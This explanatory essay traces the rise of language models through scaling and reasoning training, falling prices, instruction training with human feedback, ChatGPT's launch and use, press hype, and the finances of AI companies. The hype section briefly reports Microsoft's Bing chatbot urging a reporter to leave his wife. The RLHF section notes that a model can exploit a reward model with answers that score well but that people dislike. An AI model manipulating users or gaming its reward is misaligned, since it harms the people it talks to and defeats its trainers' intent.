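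Models trained like this, often called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. People had already found that writing out steps helped. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" could improve a model's answers without further training.

Writing more steps also uses more compute for each answer. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much compute as one with 100. Game programs had long used extra compute in a similar way, by searching longer before a move. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play.

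Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of this training somewhat, because most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, the kind used to train reasoning models. Stanford HAI also reports that leading models improved by 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be difficult for AI.

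Results are more mixed on less clearly defined work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A contract, unlike a game, still has no automatic score. Developers can have another model grade such work, but the training is then limited by how well that model grades.

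Computing has grown for both training and running models. The 2017 translation network took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Three years later, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, nearly 14,000 times as many. More recently, running models has become more important. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

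### The same answers for much less money

Scale made models better, and many people could afford to use them because the price of a given level of performance fell quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

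Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. After two years the rate drops to about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates are lower or more varied. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites a study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test but a 3.2-fold fall on another. Prices also differ from costs, since a company may sell answers at a loss to win customers. Still, prices have clearly fallen, and by too much for subsidies to explain most of the fall. A company that cut its prices 100-fold without cutting its costs would soon lose almost the whole cost of every answer.

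The most capable models have not become cheaper in the same way. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, partly because these models do more work per question. Users can buy last year's performance for much less, or pay more for a better answer.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Some researchers see these results as one case of a general rule. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He gives falling computing costs as the main reason. Building in expert knowledge helps at first, but the improvement levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He calls the lesson bitter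 because researchers like to see their own understanding of a problem succeed.

AlphaZero's win over Stockfish fits the rule well. Language models fit it too, since nobody wrote them a grammar.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that researchers had moved human design into the structure of the networks rather than eliminating it. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise an object anywhere in an image because people designed them to. The later AlphaFold 2 supports his point, since many parts designed specifically for proteins contributed to its accuracy. But its designers had relatively few measured protein structures to train it on, and built-in knowledge is most valuable where examples are scarce. Text is plentiful, which helps explain why a fairly plain design worked so well for language.

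In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Their basic training method existed for decades before graphics chips, designed for video games, made large networks practical.

The transformer's success fits this description closely. Its main advantage over recurrent networks was that it used graphics chips more fully. Recurrent networks might have done much better on chips suited to long sequences of steps that each depend on the last. Comparing the two on existing chips can't settle this, and companies have little reason to design chips for a method that few people use. Scaling results are therefore good evidence of how transformers perform on today's hardware, but they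 only weakly support the claim that no other architecture could have done as well.

Hooker has since questioned whether bigger is always better, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her evidence includes small models that beat much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

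Parameter counts exaggerate that gap. Meta reported training Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama-3 used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Either version of the Chinchilla formula would still predict a lower loss for Falcon. Better data, better methods or further training after text prediction must therefore explain why Llama-3 performed better, so Hooker is right that compute alone does not determine performance.

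This does not show that extra compute has stopped helping, because comparing a new small model with an old large one mixes the effect of size with several years of better methods, which developers can also apply to large models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes nearly the opposite view from Hooker's and calls more computing "the key to AI progress", though it also gives weight to data and new methods. Epoch AI has itself estimated, in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

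The evidence up to late 2026 supports a moderate version of Sutton's argument. Chinchilla showed that adding parameters alone was never the best way to use a given amount of computing power, and the formula barely applies to reasoning training or longer answers. But capabilities have improved faster since developers found these new ways to use computing power, so scaling in the broad sense has not ended. People came up with the ideas that made the extra computing worthwhile (the transformer, a better balance between model size and training text, and practice on problems with checkable answers). *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note based on experience of training models, likewise warns that gains from scale do not come automatically.

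Scale explains how one model came to do so many things, but not why the public noticed in November 2022. Chinchilla was already better than GPT-3 on most tests in March of that year. DeepMind described it in a paper but did not offer it to the public, and few people outside the field heard of it.

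## What did a chat interface add?

The chat window let people with no technical training use a language model, but several earlier chatbots had one and never caught on. ChatGPT was also free, open to almost anyone, and trained to follow instructions on a wide range of subjects, a combination none of the earlier chatbots had.

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers in June 2020 through an API, which lets one program send text to another and get a reply. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) counted English-language posts about GPT-3 and ChatGPT up to late March 2023. There were 237,190 about GPT-3 in 33 months, or about 230 a day, and 1,751,065 about ChatGPT in less than four months, or about 15,000 a day.

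The two and a half years between the products are a partial natural experiment, because several things changed in that time but not all at once.

| What changed | When outsiders could first use it |
|---|---|
| A large model trained to predict text (GPT-3) | June 2020 |
| Instruction training | January 2021 as a trial, and as the API's default from January 2022 |
| An improved underlying model (GPT-3.5) | 2022, through the API |
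| Extra training on conversations | 30 November 2022 |
| A free chat page | 30 November 2022 |

The first three changes brought no surge in public interest. Ten months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that instruction-trained models had become the standard ones on the API. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told MIT Technology Review that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year when ChatGPT was released (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). His colleague John Schulman said in the same article that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in ability between the models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

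Another GPT-3.5 model offers a closer comparison with ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both. The other model had also learned from human feedback, but OpenAI offered it to developers without a free chat page. Miyazaki and colleagues found only 5,749 usable posts that mentioned GPT-3.5 by name, too few to keep in their analysis. A product name is easier to remember than a version number, which exaggerates the gap, but about 300 times as many posts mentioned ChatGPT.

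Easy access seems to have helped other kinds of generative AI attract attention too. The image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which the public could use in 2022, each drew about 1,000 posts a day, roughly four times as many as GPT-3.

### How instruction training works

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which often differs from doing what a user asks. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, because the original request could easily have come from a list of exercises. Adding worked examples to a request helped, but took practice.

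*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

1. **Written demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, most of which came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, using about 13,000 requests. This is the same kind of training as before, but on examples of an assistant doing what someone asked.

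2. **Rankings and a reward model.** The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.

3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read them.

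The reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the same curve as the carrot example:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 73%. If the contractor preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a model trained hard against it can find strange answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when the model moved too far from the one produced in the first step:

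reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2. If the model has become 50 times as likely to write it, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 50, or 0.39, and the reward falls to 1.61.

The reward model is a rough substitute for the exact results that AlphaZero got from finished games. Its accuracy is limited partly because people disagree. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 70% of other contractors' choices.

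### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used for training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 received examples to help it follow instructions.

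InstructGPT's answers also contained fewer made-up facts. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, they included something false or unsupported 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

The choice of training examples mattered too. OpenAI trained other copies of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of those copies almost 80% of the time. Academic collections contain many tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while 57% of requests were for open-ended writing or ideas.

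Most of the judges had also produced the training data, which could have biased them toward InstructGPT. But a separate group of contractors preferred it about as often, and so did judges looking at requests that customers had written for GPT-3.

The result is strong evidence that instruction training made the models more pleasant and useful, but it doesn't show that a small model knew as much as a large one. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. Scores on some academic tests fell at first, until the team mixed ordinary text prediction back into the third step. Scale had given GPT-3 most of its abilities, and instruction training let people use them by making an ordinary request.

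### What conversation added

To make ChatGPT, OpenAI hired trainers who wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. It combined these with the InstructGPT data and repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning. ChatGPT gives the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so a user can write "make it shorter" without pasting the text again. Schulman told Heaven that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth". A poor first answer is less of a problem when the user can say what is wrong with it.

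When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) illustrated the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described how excited he was. ChatGPT's answer stated that Columbus died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come. One example that a company picks for its own announcement is weak evidence, but Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, also told Heaven that the conversational data had made a big difference.

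OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. It also said the model was too wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

### Why earlier chatbots did not catch on

People have been able to type to a computer and get a conversational reply since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. Some users responded to it with strong emotion. A chat window alone was probably not enough to make ChatGPT popular, since far more capable chatbots than ELIZA came out before it and did not become popular.

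| Chatbot | Developer and year | Who could use it | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft, 2016 | Anyone on Twitter | Broad abilities and protection against abuse |
| LaMDA | Google, 2021 | Google staff, later small groups of testers | Public access |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta, August 2022 | Adults in the United States | Reliable answers and training on a wide range of tasks |
| Sparrow | DeepMind, September 2022 | Researchers and study participants | Public access |
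| Galactica | Meta, November 2022 | Anyone, for three days | Conversation and training from human feedback |

Tay was free and easy to use, but it could do little except make small talk. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. BlenderBot 3 was a much larger model that could search the web, but Meta had trained it mainly to chat. Bareis (2026) writes in *Ask Me Anything* that it gave false answers and that Meta's compliance department shut it down.

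Galactica wrote scientific text, including research summaries and encyclopaedia-style articles. Less than two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta withdrew the public demonstration after scientists showed that the model produced convincing nonsense.

LaMDA and Sparrow were closer to ChatGPT. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with human feedback and given it internet access, which ChatGPT did not have at first. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had withheld Sparrow for safety reasons, and Google was still introducing LaMDA in a test environment. LaMDA made headlines in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient, but few readers could try it themselves, and the story faded.

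ChatGPT also gave false answers, so these alone can't explain why the others failed. People's expectations probably mattered too. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who need accurate text, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI made a similar point to Heaven, saying that a single factual error by Google's or Microsoft's chatbot became a big issue because people expected a search engine.

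These cases suggest that a chat window, free access and a large model were not enough without training that made the model useful for many tasks. They also suggest that a capable chatbot could not become popular while its developer kept it private. But there are only five cases, and each differed from ChatGPT in several ways, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

### From one million users to 1.2 billion

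OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Its managers had decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on products for particular fields, according to a Forbes article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company. Staff then bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

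| Date | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million in total |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month (an outside estimate) |
| September 2025 | 700 million a week |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| July 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion a week |

ChatGPT grew fast, but more slowly than OpenAI had planned. Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reports that the company had meant to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. It announced that it had passed that number on 31 July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The November figure comes from an interview with Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). All of these figures except the January 2023 estimate are the company's own counts.

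Price still seems to matter. In December 2026 OpenAI said that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That is about one weekly user in twelve, so most people use it for free.

### What people do with it

The largest study of ChatGPT's use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard released in September 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute, with which Deming is associated, puts it at about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. The figures may describe different parts of the study. Language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers never saw the messages themselves.

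Nearly four-fifths of conversations involved practical guidance (such as tutoring or how-to advice), seeking information, or writing. Writing was the most common use at work. Only about 4% of messages concerned computer programming. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total over the study period, according to a passage quoted by Silicon Canals. Work use also grew, but more slowly.

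The study covers only consumer accounts, so it misses many people who use ChatGPT at work through a business account and many programmers who reach OpenAI's models through other software. The true share of work use is therefore higher, but most messages from hundreds of millions of consumers were unrelated to work.

Miyazaki and colleagues had found similar variety in the first four months. They extracted 93,623 requests from screenshots that people had posted on Twitter and grouped them by topic. The ten largest groups included rap lyrics, translation, role-playing games and recipes, but together made up only about 5% of the requests. People presumably posted their more entertaining exchanges, so the topics do not represent ordinary use. The screenshots also helped publicize ChatGPT. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with them in the days after the launch.

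Of the 30 occupations that Miyazaki and colleagues identified from users' profiles, 29 were more common among people posting about generative AI than on Twitter in general. They included lawyers, teachers and salespeople as well as programmers.

The biggest difference between ChatGPT and systems like AlphaGo and AlphaFold was that people could bring ChatGPT their own problems and often judge the answers themselves. One user asked for an easy meal made from beans and bread. An answer like that could be tested by cooking it, and anyone who asked for a poem could see whether it rhymed. People could watch AlphaGo play someone else, but they needed to know Go well, or trust a commentator, to see how good a move was. AlphaFold could help only with questions about proteins.

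Users couldn't always tell whether an answer was correct. The largest group of requests in the screenshots, 650 of them, was about Covid vaccination, where most people can't easily distinguish a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one. AlphaFold at least gives a confidence score with each prediction. Letting people test a system on their own problems is therefore a good way to interest them in it, but it doesn't reliably show them how accurate the system is.

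### Did hype create the demand?

Some researchers argue that companies and journalists made ChatGPT important by the way they talked about it. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis interpreted this material by looking for recurring metaphors, stories and appeals to emotion.

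Bareis finds four themes that fed the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, with invitations such as "Ask me anything!", although the models only predict text. Journalists wrote about unsettling behaviour, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a reporter to leave his wife. They also described competition between companies as an arms race, a metaphor that Bareis found more in the newspaper than in the executives' statements. Finally, well-known figures predicted either human extinction or almost unlimited benefits.

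*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It covers 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, including whether it stressed benefits or costs. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, but few articles made grand promises. More articles described AI as falling short of earlier expectations than made such promises, and over half mentioned technical limitations.

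The two studies cover different periods, so they do not conflict. Vicsek and colleagues studied newspaper articles from July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT's release. They write that later coverage may well have been hype on a large scale. If anything, their results make the change after November 2022 more striking, because these newspapers had been fairly sober about AI only months before.

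They also support part of Bareis's argument. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

A third study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covers the launch itself, examining the New York Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found tension and uncertainty about AI more often than simple enthusiasm. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable. Their findings conflict with Bareis's, though the disagreement is partly over the meaning of "hype". Bareis counts frightening predictions as hype, while Vicsek and colleagues count only very positive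 ones. The rise in sentences presenting AI as dangerous, which Ryazanov and colleagues measured, would therefore count as hype under Bareis's definition but not under Vicsek's.

Evidence of opportunism is clearer on social media, where some people were apparently using interest in AI to promote something else. Miyazaki and colleagues found that "memecoins" and "binance", both terms from cryptocurrency trading, were among the words that most distinguished posts about AI after ChatGPT's launch from earlier ones. Posts about AI also became more positive in early 2023, mainly because of those about cryptocurrency.

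None of this establishes how many users hype brought in. Bareis does not report how many of the 86 articles exaggerated, or compare them with coverage of a product that failed. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" on 3 December 2022, the day before online news coverage jumped, so famous admirers may have helped attract users even in the first week. But users were sharing screenshots by then, and most of the statements and articles that Bareis quotes date from 2023, when ChatGPT already had millions of users.

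Hype could easily persuade people to try a free chatbot once, but it less convincingly explains why more than a billion of them use it every week four years later, mostly for everyday matters.

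## Why did companies and investors put their money into language models?

A developer can sell the same language model to programmers, lawyers and students, but can sell a protein predictor mainly to biologists. Investors therefore had reason to expect much more revenue from language models, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $27 billion a quarter. Google also wanted to protect its search business, and suppliers of chips and computing helped to fund the growth of language models because they gained so much from it.

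### One training cost, many markets

Suppose a developer could build separate AI systems for 40 markets, such as contract review or tutoring, and each system would cost $50 million. If customers in each market would pay only $40 million over the system's life, every system would lose $10 million, so nobody would build any of them.

Now suppose a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to train and $5 million to adapt to each of 40 markets, for a total of $1.2 billion. It brings in the same $40 million per market, or $1.6 billion in total. The developer makes $400 million, even though no single market would bring in enough to pay for its own system.

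The developer of a language model doesn't need to know in advance which customers will pay for it. DeepMind had to choose protein folding before it could start work on AlphaFold, while OpenAI could release ChatGPT and see what people did with it.

This simple version leaves out the cost of answering users, price competition, and the short life of each model. The table adds them one at a time, again with invented numbers, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

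| Change | Left from each market | Result from 40 markets | Markets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | $400 million profit | 29 |
| Answering users costs $16 million per market | $19 million | $240 million loss | 53 |
| A rival forces prices down by a quarter | $9 million | $640 million loss | 112 |
| A better model replaces this one halfway through its expected life | $2 million | $920 million loss | 500 |

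Single-purpose systems also have running costs and rivals, but a rival general-purpose model competes in all 40 markets at once, so a price war can wipe out the developer's profit in all of them. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because lower prices attract more customers and the cost of producing an answer has fallen quickly. Still, whether the cost-spreading argument works depends on how these costs compare with revenue.

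### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's sales were running at a reported $1.6 billion a year and Anthropic's at roughly $100 million. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to figures from its audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Both companies grew much larger in 2026.

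| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue ($ billion) | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 5.7 | About 4.7 |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The Anthropic figures for the second and third quarters come from its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. The OpenAI figures come from press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The first-quarter figures are estimates calculated from second-quarter growth rates.

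Anthropic's reported revenue includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI's includes only its own share of some partner sales, so Anthropic's lead is probably smaller than it looks.

All three complications from the invented example appear in the real accounts. OpenAI's direct cost of providing its services was $7.5 billion in 2025, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and would have grown by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts.

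Because models are soon outdated, companies spend heavily on research to replace them. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue that year. Much of that work went into models it would sell later, so a fairer comparison is between 2025 revenue and the previous year's research. OpenAI had $5.6 billion left from 2025 revenue after direct costs, less than the $7.8 billion it had spent on research and development in 2024.

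OpenAI was still far from profitable in late 2026. Its third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. On an adjusted measure, the loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast.

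Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It mainly blames computing bought on short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

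Anthropic's net loss looks far worse than its operating figures. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts it at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. The operating figures are a better guide to whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the models. They suggest that cost-spreading can work at a large enough scale, though two quarters at one company are thin evidence for a whole industry.

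### What earlier systems earned

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 on revenue of £266 million. All the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research, so it is weak evidence of what outside customers would have paid. DeepMind's first profit, £44 million in 2020, also depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay.

After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM tried to turn it into a medical business. The company spent about $4 billion buying health-data firms for a division called Watson Health, then agreed in 2022 to sell much of the division, reportedly for about $1 billion. Waymo is still growing, but the Alphabet division that includes it took in about 2% as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

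Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold to design drugs, raised $600 million in 2025 and has agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to $3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. But the company has no drug on the market, and most of the $3 billion depends on drug candidates reaching agreed milestones.

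Those milestones take a long time to reach. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Cleo Abram in 2026 that developing a drug takes about ten years on average and that only about 10% of candidates pass every clinical stage. Isomorphic had 18 or 19 drug programmes at the time. If all of them reached clinical trials and succeeded at the usual rate, about two would become medicines, though the company hopes to do better. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to start charging for ChatGPT within months of its release.

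These revenues are a poor measure of how useful the systems were, because DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions and Google could use DeepMind's research in its own products. But the revenues help explain why an investor looking for a quick return would prefer a language-model company.

### How rivalry changed Google's priorities

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and committed a reported $10 billion more in January 2023. The investments gave Microsoft a stake in OpenAI, a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and a large customer for its cloud computing business. OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs and more than its revenue.

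Google had more to lose. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. DeepMind had sold itself to Google because Google promised to let it concentrate on scientific research, according to Abram. Hassabis now also had to make products that could compete with ChatGPT.

The threat to Google's search business explains much of this investment. Google's search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If chatbots took a tenth of search revenue, Google would lose about $25 billion a year, so spending heavily on language models could make sense even if they brought in no new revenue. Search growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors feared that AI was the cause. According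 to Fortune, Hassabis has argued that Google must be willing to disrupt its own products, especially search, before others do.

No company faced a similar threat from AlphaGo or AlphaFold. A search company that ignored protein folding lost none of its users.

In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". A year later, Abram read him this remark and asked what had been gained and lost. He said that ideally, leading scientists would have worked together on general AI, much as physicists do at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. He thought this might have taken one or two decades longer, but specialised systems like AlphaFold could have produced medicines, materials and new sources of energy in the meantime.

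Hassabis said that companies were locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He also saw benefits: progress was faster, the public could use systems only a few months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users found faults that no internal test would catch.

Demis Hassabis has a stake in the matter, since AlphaFold won him a Nobel Prize and Isomorphic depends on similar work. But he also runs the development of Gemini, Google's main language model, so he had little commercial reason to say he would have preferred a slower start. His account is good evidence that competition changed what Google worked on. It also supports a technical explanation, because he said language had turned out to be much easier than even optimists expected. He and his colleagues had thought it might need one to three more breakthroughs. They also knew their models' flaws so well that they did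 not realise how useful people would find the models.

### Why chip and cloud companies want language models to grow

A company that sells computing earns money every time someone uses a language model, no matter who developed it. AlphaFold created much less demand for computing. Hassabis estimated that each of the 200 million structures in its database would take ten seconds to predict. At that speed, about 64 computers could predict them all in a year, and even at a minute each, it would take only about 380. DeepMind had to make most of those predictions only once, whereas ChatGPT needs computing for every new message.

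Suppliers therefore have a reason to help language-model developers grow, sometimes by investing money that the developers then spend on the suppliers' products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to produce, the maker has spent only $3 billion overall, but it records $10 billion in sales and owns a $10 billion stake. This is a bargain if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the stake becomes worthless and the maker loses a customer.

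In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is for AI firms to invest in their suppliers or customers. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms. Deals in which one firm also supplied the other made up 16.1% of these investments by number but 46.4% by value, so they were on average about four and a half times as large as the rest. If the two measures cover the same deals, about a quarter of the money invested in AI firms came from a supplier or customer.

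Both sides have ordinary reasons for these arrangements. Developers want to secure scarce chips, and a supplier may know more about a customer's prospects than an outside investor does. But Frost and colleagues warn that the arrangements make the industry's finances harder to understand and create risks for the wider economy.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the best-known example. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Announcements like this can differ greatly from what companies finally sign. According to Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, press reports in July 2026 described $600 billion of financing between the two companies, but in August they signed a $105 billion guarantee, under which Nvidia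 pays only if OpenAI doesn't.

Francis also reports that Nvidia held stakes in its customers worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. That was slightly more than its quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion. Some of the increase presumably reflects higher valuations rather than new investment, so the total doesn't show that Nvidia financed a full quarter of its own sales.

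Cloud companies also invest in their customers. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, while Alphabet invested $10 billion in 2026 alone. Anthropic buys computing from both. Baker argues that these investments also encouraged others to invest, so a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet came directly or indirectly from those two companies.

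This fairly describes how Anthropic got started, but it explains less of the company's position in late 2026. Anthropic received $33.2 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $23 billion in those investments. OpenAI depends more on outside financing because its losses are much larger.

### Is the spending a bubble?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, almost seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic would earn in a year at their third-quarter rate. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the four companies also build warehouses, run AI for their own products and rent computing to thousands of other customers.

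But their finances are under strain. In the year to September, the four companies together had $62 billion in cash left after operating costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion the year before. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7%.

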